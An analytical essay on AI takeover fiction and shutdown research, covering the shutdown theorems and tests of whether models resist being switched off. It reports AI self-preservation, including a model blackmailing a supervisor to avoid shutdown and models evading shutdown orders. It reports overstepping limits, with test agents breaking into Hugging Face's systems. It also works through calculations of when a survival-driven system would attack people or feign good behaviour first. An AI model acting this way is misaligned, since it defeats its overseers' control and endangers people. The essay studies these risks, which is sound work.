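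Now suppose that the system also minds harming people. Each time it attacks, successfully or not, it loses some amount on the same scale of 0 to 1. Over 50 years, attacking is worth 0.95 minus this penalty and waiting is worth 0.605, so waiting is the better choice if the penalty is above about 0.345. The system therefore needs to mind harming people only a little more than a third as much as it minds being destroyed.

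Cooperation would improve the system's prospects in peace. If people and the system reached an understanding that cut the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, it would have a 95.1 per cent chance of lasting 50 years in peace, which is very slightly better than war. After about 51 years, however, attacking becomes the better option again, because even a tiny yearly risk eventually adds up to near certainty if it never goes away. A dislike of harming people is a more lasting safeguard, because a penalty above 0.95 rules out the attack over any period.

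The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that the system values nothing except its survival. Collins makes this assumption by giving the network an instruction to repair itself but no instruction about people that it will reliably follow.

Two other assumptions make the attack look better than it should. The calculation assumes that the system faces no danger after a victory, although Cahn's point about factories suggests that it might soon run out of spare parts. If it had only an even chance of lasting 50 years without human help, its chance of winning and then surviving that long would be 47.5 per cent, and it ought to wait. The calculation also assumes that the system must attack now or never. If three more years of growing human dependence raised the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent, the system would do better to behave perfectly for three years and then attack, with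 a 96.1 per cent chance overall. People could then learn very little about its intentions from its good record.

### Mathematical results about shutdown

Several researchers have tried to prove in general terms when an agent will avoid shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues published one of the best-known results in 2021, which Thorstad explains. Turner's group defines the power of a position as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. For example, a robot might be able to enter either of two rooms or switch itself off. From either room it can reach several states, but once it is off it stays off. If you shuffle the rewards among the states, most shuffles put a better reward somewhere in the rooms than in the off state, and in this sense most goals favour staying on.

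Thorstad objects that we learn little about what an actual robot will do by shuffling rewards, since a robot acts on the goals it has. He also applies the theorem's reasoning to a case where the single off state is replaced by Dreamland, a large network of states in which the robot counts sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland offers more possibilities than the rooms, so by the same reasoning most goals favour going there. If a sensible robot would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour. Moreover, even if a robot avoids shutdown, it doesn't follow that it has a reason to rule the world.

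The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a different theorem in 2024, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out. It concerns an agent that has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares about the results of tampering with its shutdown button but not about the tampering itself. If the agent prefers what it expects from staying on, it will stop people from pressing the button, and if it prefers what it expects from being off, it will press the button itself. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two.

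The system in the worked example is an agent of this kind. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down carries information. If people urgently ask a machine to stop, they have probably seen something wrong, and a machine that cares about the consequences should take that into account. A machine that respects people's wishes will also distinguish between carrying on and carrying on after someone has told it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. He admits that the dog doesn't always do what he wants, but says it is not going to eat him.

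The reply works only for machines that care to some extent about people, and neither the machine in the calculation nor Computer One does. The disagreement is therefore about what sort of machine people are likely to build. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to settle this by assuming that a trained agent is equally likely to have any goal that fits its training, however strangely that goal applies to new situations. On that assumption, they could construct new situations in which most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, because current systems do apply lessons from familiar cases to new ones. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake either.

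In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considered agents with randomly picked desires and still found some biases in their choices. These agents tend to protect their existing desires, as Bostrom expected, and to prefer choices that leave less to chance. A war against humanity would leave a lot to chance, but so would waiting to see whether people switch the agent off.

An agent may also avoid an off switch for its user's good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of a person who wants an assistant program to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the deletion code is for. Code for the new system would crash the old one. If she has the old system and the assistant asks permission, she may sensibly refuse, because she can't tell whether the code is safe. It can therefore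 be best for both of them if the assistant sometimes goes ahead without asking. Someone who saw only that it had acted without her permission might wrongly think it was behaving like Computer One.

Designers could also try to remove the survival motive. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents, which collect coins on a grid, to have no preference between a longer and a shorter life and to collect as many coins as they can in whatever time they get. The method worked on the grid. Thorstad objects that a longer life often allows an agent to do more good, so an agent that is indifferent to living longer will sometimes perform much worse. Worse performance would be hard to accept in a system that runs the electricity supply, because people want such a system to keep running and also want to be able to stop it.

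### Shutdown tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can now test how an AI system responds when told to stop. The novelist James P. Hogan imagined this experiment on a much larger scale in 1979. The results so far concern language models, which are far more limited than a network that runs the world.

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes the closest match to Collins's idea, an experiment from 2025. Researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 invented e-mails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. It had looked through its surroundings, found a person who could interfere with it and acted against him first. But the researchers had supplied both the threat of shutdown and the information it used as blackmail, and the model may simply have continued the sort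 of story that such e-mails suggest.

Thorstad also reports a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked the models to allow it, the rate fell to 0 for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 2 per cent of the time when told that the shutdown order outranked every other instruction. This supports Collins's claim that instructions to learning machines are not absolute. It gives less support to his idea of self-defence, because the models had a task to finish and, at first, nobody had told them that stopping mattered more. A team at Google DeepMind later found that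 three leading models stopped resisting completely when given either clearer instructions about how to comply or an explanation of the reason for the shutdown.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *ShutdownMod*. The team included Thornley, who proved the theorem about the shutdown button. They took records of AI systems doing software work, inserted an order to stop at various points and gave each of seven current models a way to check that the order was genuine. In 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of programming tasks, 1.4 per cent on recorded work with real developers and 3.6 per cent on a second set of programming tasks. Every model failed to comply at least once, and the highest rate for any one model across a whole set of tasks was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second programming set.

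In the recorded work with developers, about 61 per cent of refusals came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine. Across the whole test, the most common stated reasons were that the order looked suspicious, that the task came first and that the work was nearly done. Biyani and colleagues do not list a wish to stay switched on, though they do have a category for "other". When one model was told to stop because its budget was almost spent, it replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The researchers acknowledge that stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, and on one set of tasks about half of the refusals came with no reason.

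The study also bears on Collins's question of who should have authority over the switch. Most of the models refused much more often when they had no way to check an order. On the harder set of tasks, the refusal rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0 to 23 per cent. But some models were too willing to stop, which is a problem because saboteurs can also use a switch that works for anyone. When the researchers hid a false order in the data that the models were reading, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen ignored all 32.

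None of these trials gave a model control of anything that people depend on. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills went beyond the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by how the test scored them. Collins was right that machines might harm outsiders without malice. But on METR's account the agents were looking for information about how they were scored, rather than defending themselves or competing for a niche, which makes the incident look more like a specification failure. Such a failure is also harder to prevent than the fault in Computer One, because a company can leave out an instruction to self-repair, but it can hardly train or test an agent without scoring it.

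## How do earlier stories turn a helpful machine into a ruler?

The trouble in *Computer One* starts with an instruction about the network's own upkeep. In three earlier stories, someone tells a machine to protect people, run their economy or keep their country safe, and the machine does this so thoroughly that it ends up governing them. None of these machines is motivated by self-repair or hatred.

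### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson's novelette appeared in 1947 in Astounding Science Fiction, the leading American science fiction magazine of the time. Its hero, Underhill, sells household androids in the small town of Two Rivers and can hardly pay his bills. The androids are big and stupid. His own android clears the table before anyone has eaten, and he has to repeat a command slowly, at the right pitch, to make it lay the table again. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a new showroom on a lot that was vacant the week before. It sells small, black, graceful machines called humanoids, whose nameplates carry the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm".

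A humanoid offers him a free home trial and gives him a brochure. In one picture a woman stoops over a stove, and in the next she relaxes while a humanoid waits on her. The humanoid also says that its kind have eliminated unhappiness on many other planets, and that it is time to discuss liquidating his business.

Soon humanoids working for free have replaced the town's police officers and bank tellers, and Underhill has lost his business. The humanoids watch everything people do and prevent anything that might hurt them. They take away people who resist and operate on their brains, and the patients come back happy.

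The motto on the humanoids' nameplate requires them to obey men and guard them from harm, but doesn't rank the two duties. When a man wants to do something dangerous, the duties conflict, and the humanoids' help becomes control because they put guarding first. A customer could not learn this from a free trial, because as long as he asks only for things like dinner or a clean floor, obeying him and guarding him require the same action. By the time he asks for something risky, the humanoids have already taken over as the police.

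When Underhill gets home that first afternoon, his ten-year-old son is kicking a football in the street. Suppose that a year of this carries a one in a thousand chance of a broken leg, and score a broken leg as −1. A machine that counts only injuries scores a year of football at −0.001 and a year of sitting on the sofa at 0, so it makes the boy sit on the sofa. It would do the same if the risk were one in a million. If it also valued his enjoyment at more than 0.001, it would let him play even at the original risk. The humanoids therefore don't have to value safety unusually highly to ban every risk, as long as they value nothing else.

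The humanoids evidently count unhappiness as a harm, which lets them square brain surgery with their motto even though cutting into a healthy brain is surely a harm too. They take contentment as proof that they have removed the unhappiness. They can therefore help a man who hates the new rules by changing either the rules or him, and nothing in the motto favours changing the rules. People usually discover that they have given a bad instruction because somebody objects to the results, but the humanoids treat the objection as an illness and remove it by surgery.

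A central relay on a distant planet, Wing IV, runs all the humanoids. The opening scene hints at this. When the first humanoid greets Underhill by name, he suspects that a local salesman is prompting it from behind a partition, but then another humanoid, fresh out of its packing crate, also knows his name. Smashing one humanoid would achieve nothing, but somebody could switch off the whole system at the relay.

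The humanoids' inventor is Sledge, an old man who lodges with the Underhills. Sixty years earlier he had discovered a force called rhodomagnetics, which led to a war that destroyed his planet. He then built the humanoids to look after people. In his experience people were the danger, so he protected the humanoids against human interference. That stopped people from misusing them, but it also meant that nobody could correct them.

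The warning also comes from Sledge, who has little credibility. He has no money and lodges with Underhill, whose wife took him in after he collapsed in the street. Underhill privately awards lodgers a point for every impossible thing they tell him, and he believes Sledge only after the humanoids have taken over the town. The two men aim a rhodomagnetic beam at Wing IV to destroy the relay, but they fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who afterwards remembers nothing of his past and says he is happy. They then drive Underhill home. Underhill, who mended a screen door for pleasure at the start of the story, now sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

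In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson explained where the story came from. He wrote it just after the war, when the atomic bomb had made him think that people with the best intentions might cause disasters. He noticed a more personal source only much later. He had spent his first three years on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother was so afraid of scorpions and mountain lions that she kept him in a crib long after he needed to crawl. He felt overprotected by people "whom I couldn't hate because I loved them".

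The crib was a reasonable way for his mother to protect a baby from the scorpions on the floor, as long as somebody eventually let him out. Sledge's instruction contains nothing about growing up, so the humanoids treat an adult engineer exactly as they would an infant.

### The Humanoids

Williamson told McCaffery that "With Folded Hands" had come out just as he wanted. He was less satisfied with the sequel, which the magazine serialized in 1948 and which became a book, *The Humanoids*, in 1949. The magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, had become interested in Joseph Rhine's experiments on psychic powers at Duke University and suggested that people might use such powers against the machines.

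The novel takes place about ninety years later on another planet. Clay Forester, a government physicist, is working on a rhodomagnetic bomb against hostile neighbours when the humanoids arrive and stop his research. They also forbid tobacco, alcohol and driving. When his wife complains of boredom, they give her a drug that wipes out most of her mind. Forester joins a band of rebels who can read thoughts and teleport, and he sets out for Wing IV to change the instruction at its source, but he fails. The inventor, whom Williamson now calls Mansfield, explains why the humanoids are a good thing. Forester isn't convinced, so the humanoids treat his mind, and he wakes thirty years later with no wish to resist.

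The humanoids are plainly a catastrophe in the novelette, but a reader of the novel could decide that they were right. Forester was building a weapon for a war between planets, and the humanoids prevented him from using it. The inventor, who regretted his work in the novelette, defends it in the novel, and even Forester, the hero, ends up agreeing with him. But Forester's agreement isn't evidence that the humanoids were good for people, because after the treatment he would have agreed either way.

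Williamson meant the ending as a tragedy, seen through the eyes of brainwashed people who believe they are happy. He said that perhaps fifty newspapers reviewed the book and that no two reviewers read the ending the same way. McCaffery, in one of his questions, says psychic powers defeated the humanoids, which is nearly the opposite of what happens to Forester. Williamson tried to work out an alternative in another sequel, *The Humanoid Touch*, in 1980.

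### "The Evitable Conflict"

By 1947, readers of the magazine were used to friendly robots. Isaac Asimov had set out his Three Laws of Robotics in his 1942 story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey people unless that would break the First. Under the Third, it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

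The Libertarian Futurist Society, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, argues that Williamson was looking at Asimov's vision from a different angle, not going back to the old theme of monstrous robots. The wording of the Laws supports this. They rank protection above obedience, as the humanoids do, and a robot that took the First Law strictly would also have to confiscate the boy's football. Asimov's robots usually avoid this because they have a more sensible idea of what counts as harm, which the Law doesn't supply.

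Asimov published his own story of a benevolent takeover, "The Evitable Conflict", in June 1950. It is set in 2052, when each of Earth's four regions has an enormous computer, called a Machine, that manages its economy. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, learns that the Machines have been making small mistakes. He questions the officials in charge of the regions and finds that the mistakes have harmed people and companies connected with the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. Byerley concludes that the Society's members have been ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he wants to suppress the movement.

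Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him this won't work because the mistakes are deliberate. The Machines believe humanity needs them, and they are quietly doing a little harm to the people who might get rid of them.

According to Calvin, the Machines have widened the First Law, so that no machine may harm humanity or, by doing nothing, let humanity come to harm. No programmer made the change, but a Machine could have made it alone, because almost every decision in managing an economy harms somebody. If a Machine closes one mine and opens another, the miners at the first lose their jobs, and if it leaves things as they are, somebody else goes without work. It cannot obey a flat ban on harming any person, so it has to compare harms. Once it adds up the harms to different people and chooses the smallest total, it is serving humanity as a whole, and it may sacrifice an individual.

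Under the original Law, a Machine could not deliberately ruin even one career, but a Machine that merely added up harms could ruin many to prevent its own abolition. Suppose that the world has 3 billion people, that losing a career counts as a harm of 1, and that abolishing the Machines would do each person a ten-thousandth as much harm. Abolition would then do a total harm of 300,000, so the Machine could ruin nearly 300,000 careers to prevent it.

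The wider Law also moves self-protection from the bottom of the list to the top. Under the Third Law, a robot has to accept destruction if people order it to. But a Machine that believes humanity cannot manage without it can protect itself under the First Law, and may then disobey people or deceive them. Self-protection has become an instrumental goal, derived from a rule that was supposed to put people first. Collins feared that a learning computer would gradually lose its rule against harming people, whereas Asimov's Machines keep the rule and become dangerous because they extend it to humanity as a whole.

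The Machines control less than Computer One does. They issue instructions to people who run factories, and would be powerless if everyone ignored them. But everyone has reason to follow good economic advice, and if a few people ignore it, a Machine can detect this and adjust for it. Help becomes control when the Machines start giving advice to keep their position, and nobody notices because it looks the same as their other advice.

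Calvin sees this as good news. She argues that people never controlled their own future, because they were always at the mercy of the climate and of economic forces they did not understand. Now the Machines can manage the Earth's resources well enough to supply everyone, so nations have nothing left to fight about. Wars once seemed inevitable but have become "evitable". The downside is that a few of the Machines' opponents end up in worse jobs, which is much milder than the brain surgery in Williamson. In his study *Fantastyka i futurologia*, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem praised the story's central idea as a serious contribution to thinking about the future.

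The comparison with the climate is weak, however. People could study forces such as drought and gradually learn to resist them, for example by building irrigation canals, whereas the Machines act against those who resist them, even arranging for an engineer's dismissal. They also keep their plan secret to avoid anger, so nobody can check whether they are right about what is good for humanity or notice if they later go wrong. Byerley discovers the plan only because it has caused some visible inefficiency. The 2004 film *I, Robot* takes the alarming view and gives the Machines' role to a computer, V.I.K.I., that the heroes have to destroy.

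The story is hopeful if the reader trusts Calvin's account of the Machines' motives. She infers goodwill from the First Law and the small scale of the harm. But Machines that only wanted to stay in power would also remove their opponents quietly and do no more damage than they needed to. The two kinds of Machine would behave differently only if humanity became better off without them, and by then there might be nobody in a senior position inclined to say so. Roger Williams later put a computer bound by the Three Laws at the centre of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*.

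### Colossus

D. F. Jones, a Royal Navy commander in the Second World War, made the machine in his novel *Colossus* (1966) a weapon. The novel is set in the 1990s, when the United States of North America gives a computer inside the Rocky Mountains complete control of its nuclear missiles. The computer's chief designer, Charles Forbin, tells the President he has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the President is delighted to be rid of the responsibility.

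His government deliberately makes the transfer irreversible. An enemy may doubt that a frightened president would fire the missiles, but has less reason to doubt that a machine nobody can call off would do so. The decision makes sense as military strategy, but it means that the country's safety depends on the machine having no off switch.

Colossus soon reports that another computer like it exists. The Soviet Union then admits to having built one, Guardian, for the same purpose. Colossus asks for a direct line to Guardian. Forbin is surprised that Colossus has taken the initiative, but the request seems to fit its job of defending the country, so he agrees. Guardian makes the same request to its own side, and both governments approve.

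In the novel, the computers begin by exchanging mathematics and soon move on to scientific theories that no human has thought of, too fast for the experts on either side to follow. In the film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), they start with the two times table, which amuses the people watching, and end with a private language that nobody can read. In both versions, the governments can no longer tell whether the computers are trading military secrets.

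The two leaders therefore agree to cut the line. The computers demand that the leaders restore it, and when they refuse, Colossus launches a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian launches one at Texas. Neither computer will shoot down the approaching missile until the line is open again. The leaders give in, and the computers destroy the missiles in time to save the targets, but the explosions still kill thousands of people. In the film, the American missile gets through and destroys an oil field and a town in Siberia, and the Soviet government announces that a meteorite hit the town.

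The ultimatum works because the leaders could lose cities, while the computers risk only a communications line. The next ultimatum will work even better, since nobody can now think the computers are bluffing. Colossus already had this power, because it had controlled the missiles from its first day, but nobody had refused it anything before.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* treats the novel as an early account of an arms race between two countries that speeds up a machine takeover. It pairs Jones with Cade, who made a similar argument in 1966 without a story. Cade thought that a government with a superhuman computer would get worse advice if it limited the information the computer received, but would in effect surrender the country to the computer's judgement if it did not. Cade expected the government to surrender, because otherwise a rival that had already done so would dominate it.

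Jones agreed with Cade about the race, but Cade expected one country's machine to overpower the other countries, whereas in *Colossus* the two machines join forces and both countries lose. This is also a problem for Andrew's suggestion that loyal machines would help people against breakaway ones. Each government had built its computer to protect it from the other side, but the computers turned out to have more in common with each other than with their owners. Andrew could correctly reply that neither machine was ever loyal, but the governments did not discover this until they needed that loyalty.

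Forbin then tries sabotage. He and Kupri, the Soviet scientist who created Guardian, plan to disable the warheads gradually during routine maintenance. The plan is sensible because it would leave Colossus with nothing to threaten people with, and it doesn't require anyone to outthink Colossus about science or strategy. But the computers order Kupri's death because they no longer need him, and they watch Forbin constantly through cameras and microphones. Forbin's colleague Cleo Markham pretends to be his mistress so that they can be alone, and she carries his messages to their other colleagues.

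It is difficult to disable so many missiles in secret. Suppose there are 300 warheads and each has a 99 per cent chance of being disabled without Colossus noticing, independently of the others. The chance of disabling them all unnoticed is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Disabling most of them would not be enough, since a computer with ten working missiles can still destroy ten cities. In the novel, Colossus detects the sabotage, detonates one of the altered warheads in its silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles as punishment. The film adds a second plot, in which programmers try to overload Colossus during a routine test, and Colossus has them shot.

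By now Colossus has announced that it rules the world. It orders Forbin to build an even better computer on the Isle of Wight and evicts all the island's residents. In the film the island is Crete, which has half a million people. Colossus debates its plans for improving humanity with Forbin and tells him that people will in time respect and even love it. Forbin replies "Never!", but the novel's last word is "Never?", with a question mark that the film leaves out.

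In a 2013 review, the novelist William Hertling found the technology unrealistic even for 1966 and the treatment of Markham dated, but still found the takeover thrilling. He thought Colossus had every advantage: superior intelligence, total surveillance and disregard for human life. Intelligence is the least important of these to the plot. A much stupider computer could have won the first confrontation if it controlled the missiles and was willing to use them. Colossus defeats the sabotage through surveillance.

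### How far are these specification failures?

"With Folded Hands" is the only clear case of the three. *AI Risk & Opportunity* describes it as a "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's term for carrying out an instruction in a way that follows its wording but defeats its purpose. The timeline also quotes I. J. Good, who wrote in 1959 that the important thing would be to give very intelligent machines "the aim of serving human beings". In Williamson's story, published twelve years earlier, the machines have that aim printed on their chests. Good was right that the aim matters, but "serving" needs to be explained in much more detail before anyone should build a machine around it.

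A specification failure comes from following an instruction as written. Asimov's Machines do almost the opposite, departing from the wording of the First Law to follow what they take to be its spirit. Sledge might have prevented his disaster with a better-worded instruction, such as one that let adults take risks with their own lives. Rewording the First Law would not necessarily restrain the Machines, because they would interpret the new wording too.

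*Colossus* lies somewhere between the two. The result looks like a specification failure, because the government wanted a defence against nuclear attack and did not think to add that people should keep governing themselves. But Colossus also goes well beyond its instructions, since defending North America does not, on any ordinary reading, include taking over the enemy's country and redesigning human society.

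These machines' decisions also come with reasons, unlike those of a misdirected satnav. The humanoids politely explain their rules, Colossus argues with Forbin about politics, and Calvin speaks for the silent Machines. Nobody wonders whether a satnav was right to send a lorry under a low bridge, but a reader of *Colossus* has to consider whether enforced peace would be better than a nuclear war, and the answer isn't obvious.

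The machines' explanations make the stories more interesting but can also mislead. They suggest that a dangerous machine would have a philosophy and would tell people about it, perhaps in time for them to object. A real system that harmed people by following a bad instruction might have no view about humanity. Even in the stories, the explanation comes too late for people to act on it. Colossus could still destroy Los Angeles even if Forbin won their debate.

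### Would a clever machine know what its makers meant?

A natural objection to the humanoids is that a machine that understands people well enough to rule them should understand their instructions as well as a sensible employee would. The humanoids know Underhill's name, run a business and perform delicate brain surgery, so they should realize that "guard men from harm" was not meant to include taking away a boy's football. On this view, the plot needs a machine that is brilliant at everything except working out what it has been asked to do.

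The humanoids may know what Sledge meant and still act on what he built into them. The objection would be decisive if they had misunderstood him, but understanding an intention is different from sharing it. A fraudster has to understand what his victim wants in order to cheat her. People know that sexual desire evolved because it produced children, and they use contraception anyway. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which implies that machines could also understand an intention without sharing it.

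In Asimov's story, the Machines hide their plan because they expect it to anger people. To expect this, they must understand what people want, and they use that understanding to keep people from getting it.

The order of events matters too. Sledge fixed the instruction in the relay before any machine could have understood his reasons. When the humanoids later learned more about people, they became better at carrying out the instruction but had no reason to replace it. The objection is stronger against a system that understands people before it receives its task. Today's language models learn a good deal about what people usually mean from their training text, so a designer could try to make a model act on the intended meaning of a request instead of its literal wording.

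The designer would still have to make the model act on the intended meaning, because a model can understand a request without following it. In the shutdown tests that Thorstad reports, Grok 4 usually avoided shutdown even when researchers asked it not to, though the request was not hard to understand. Other models complied, so understanding and compliance need separate tests.

Even a machine that shared its maker's intention would be unsafe if the intention were bad or the maker later changed his mind. Sledge wanted to end war by taking dangerous choices away from people, and the humanoids did what he wanted. He later changed his mind, but he had built them to prevent anyone who did so from interfering.

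## How do earlier stories make connection and dependence the danger?

The trouble with Sledge's humanoids came from the instructions he gave them. In another group of stories, people lose control even without a bad instruction, either because they have forgotten how to live without the machine or because they have joined so many machines together that the whole does something no part could do.

### "The Machine Stops"

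In E. M. Forster's story of 1909, everyone lives alone in a small underground room. Buttons bring food, music and hot baths, and people see and talk to one another on a glowing plate. One worldwide Machine supplies all this. Vashti, who lectures on music from her armchair, is happy with the arrangement, but her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, is not. He exercises until he is strong enough to climb out to the surface, but the Machine's repair equipment drags him back.

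Taylor and Dorin describe this equipment, which Forster calls the mending apparatus, as an early image of a machine that maintains itself. Years later it begins to fail. The music picks up strange noises and the bathwater starts to smell. Vashti complains, a committee reassures her, and people eventually get used to each fault. When the beds fail to appear one night, the committee admits that the mending apparatus needs repair. Finally the light and air fail, and the people underground die, including Vashti and Kuno.

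Such a decline can be slow at first and then very quick. Suppose that 1,000 things break each month and the mending apparatus can repair 1,050. If wear cuts its capacity by 10 per cent, to 945, it leaves 55 faults unrepaired each month, or 660 after a year. In a worldwide system, hardly anybody would notice 660 minor faults such as cold baths. But some of the unrepaired faults are in the mending apparatus itself, so its capacity keeps falling and the backlog grows faster. The best time to act is while the faults are still trivial, but that is when the committee tells everyone not to worry.

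By then nobody can act anyway. The better each worker knows his own part of the Machine, the less he understands his neighbour's, and no one understands the whole. An off switch wouldn't help these people, because the Machine is stopping by itself and they want it to keep running. They have lost control in the sense that they can't correct it.

Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, according to Taylor and Dorin. Butler had expected machines to keep needing people to repair them. In Forster's story the Machine repairs itself, so people have no work to do for it and are out of practice at doing anything for themselves. Kuno believes that a few people survive on the surface, much as Collins's externals do underground.

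Taylor and Dorin also describe a gentler version, "The Machine" (1935), by John W. Campbell, who later edited Williamson. A machine provides for a human-like race so well that they lose their intelligence and treat it as a god. It decides that it is bad for them and leaves the planet so that they can learn to live independently. For the inhabitants, this is the same event that kills everybody in Forster's story, because they lose the machine they depend on. Whether the loss helps them or kills them depends on how many can still grow food.

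### "A Logic Named Joe"

Murray Leinster's story appeared in Astounding in 1946, when a computer filled a room. In the story, households own "logics", terminals with a screen and keys that connect to a central store of information. People use them for news, weather, telephone calls and business records. The narrator repairs logics for a living.

One logic, Joe, leaves the factory with a tiny fault that makes it unusually resourceful. It only wants to be helpful. It makes every logic in the network start offering to answer any question, and it turns off the filters that used to block dangerous answers. People ask how to get rid of a wife without being caught, or how to make money without earning it, and the logics tell them.

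The narrator begs a technician at the centre to shut the network down. The technician refuses because the logics do the bookkeeping and carry the messages for the whole of society, and people no longer remember how to manage without them. Unlike Forster's people, he has a switch that works, but he has to weigh a few days of ingenious crime against the immediate loss of banking, news and the telephone. On the first day, the crime isn't worse than that loss. By the second day the crime has grown worse, but a shutdown would still do as much harm as before. A society in this position can sensibly put off the decision every day until it is too late.

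Leinster gives his characters a way out by making the fault local. The narrator traces it to one family's logic, disconnects it and puts it in his cellar. He does what Cahn later suggested, cutting one connection and leaving the rest of the network running. This works only because Joe is a single machine in a living room. If the fault had been in the central store, or if Joe had copied itself into the other logics, the narrator would have faced the technician's problem again, that stopping the fault meant shutting down the whole network.

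Hannes Alfvén, a Swedish physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, published *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) under the name Olof Johannesson. The book is a history of computers written in the far future. People hand over more and more of their affairs to a computer network, it breaks down, and most of them die. The survivors rebuild it to run without human help, so that it can't collapse the same way again. An engineer might well recommend this after the disaster in Forster's story. But the change that makes the network more reliable also makes people unnecessary to it, which removes the protection Butler was counting on.

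### Joining the machines together

Publishers Weekly compared *Computer One* with Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), which it called a classic. In the story, which is about a page long, engineers have connected all the giant computers on 96 billion planets. One engineer solders the last joint and throws the switch. Another asks whether there is a God, a question no single computer has been able to answer. "Yes, *now* there is a God," the machine replies. The first engineer grabs for the switch to turn it off, but a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut.

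Brown's story is a joke, so it doesn't need to explain why combined knowledge would bring a wish to survive, or how a calculating machine could throw lightning from a clear sky. But its engineers make a mistake that people could also make in a serious project. They connect all the computers at once, so they learn what the combined machine is like only when it is complete. If they had first connected two planets, then ten, they might have noticed something before they needed to switch the machine off.

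In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", a short story from the 1960s, every telephone in the world rings at the same moment, just after satellites have joined the national telephone systems into one. A group of engineers discuss the call during the day, while automatic equipment everywhere goes wrong. One of them suggests that the network now has as many switches as a brain has cells and has woken up. It behaves like a baby, trying out the many things it can reach. By the time the engineers think of shutting down the satellites, it is too late.

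In Clarke's story, the danger comes from ordinary public works rather than a laboratory. Brown's engineers intended to build something cleverer than themselves, but Clarke's only wanted better telephone calls, so they had no reason to prepare for a mind or provide a way to stop one.

### Could connection produce a mind or a purpose?

In *AI and Sci-Fi*, a lecture to a research institute in Canada, the novelist Robert J. Sawyer (2012) says he thinks Clarke is right, and cites human history as evidence. By his account, people with brains as large as ours appeared 200,000 years ago, but for 150,000 years they made no art or jewellery and buried nothing of value with their dead. Then all three practices appeared together. He concludes that consciousness emerged on its own in brains that had evolved for other purposes, and that it could do the same in a network.

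Archaeologists would dispute Sawyer's dates, since they have found shell beads and graves much older than 50,000 years. But even if the dates are right, his example counts against Clarke's story, in which the number of connections is the whole explanation. Sawyer says the brain had the same size and shape before and after the change. If so, an increase in connections can't have caused it.

The number also depends on how one counts. Neuroscientists' estimates for the connections in a human brain run to about 100 trillion. Suppose that a telephone network has 300 million telephones. If every pair that could be connected counts as a link, the network has

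300 million × 300 million ÷ 2 = 45,000 trillion links,

or 450 times as many as the brain. By this measure about 14 million telephones would be enough, and the United States had that many by the early 1920s without any sign of a mind. If only the calls in progress count, the network has at most 150 million links, since each telephone is connected to one other, and the brain has more than 600,000 times as many. So the network either woke up half a century before Clarke's story takes place or is nowhere near waking up.

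What the connections do matters more than how many there are. In a brain, they change with use, which is how people learn. Alfred Marshall understood this in 1867. In his mechanical brain, as Taylor and Dorin describe it, a band tightened whenever the two wheels it joined moved at the same time, so that moving one would later tend to move the other. A telephone exchange doesn't change in this way. After two people hang up, the next call goes through exactly as it would have if they had never spoken.

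This doesn't rule out a network becoming a mind, but it means that a writer who wants one to wake has to add something to the wiring, such as a way of learning. The writer also has to add a purpose, because a mind might not want to do anything in particular. Clarke's comparison with a baby implies a purpose without stating it, because every baby is born wanting food.

Two other writers gave their machines a purpose more openly. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the great powers build underground computers to run a world war. The computers join into a single conscious machine, AM, which kills everyone except five people it keeps alive to torture. These five are the last survivors, though Sawyer calls them simulated. AM hates people because they gave it a mind and nothing to do with it except fight. Its aim therefore comes from the job it was built for, and connection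 only removes the enemy computers that might have opposed it. Hatred makes AM more frightening than Computer One but less dangerous in one respect, because it wants to keep a few people alive.

In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student named Gregory Burgess writes a program to break into other people's computers over telephone lines. He gives it something like hunger, so that it looks for more memory, and something like fear, so that it avoids detection. The program has both drives before it spreads, and it is the program, not the network itself, that becomes intelligent, because it has found enough room. Of all these accounts of how a networked machine gets its motives, Ryan's leaves the least unexplained.

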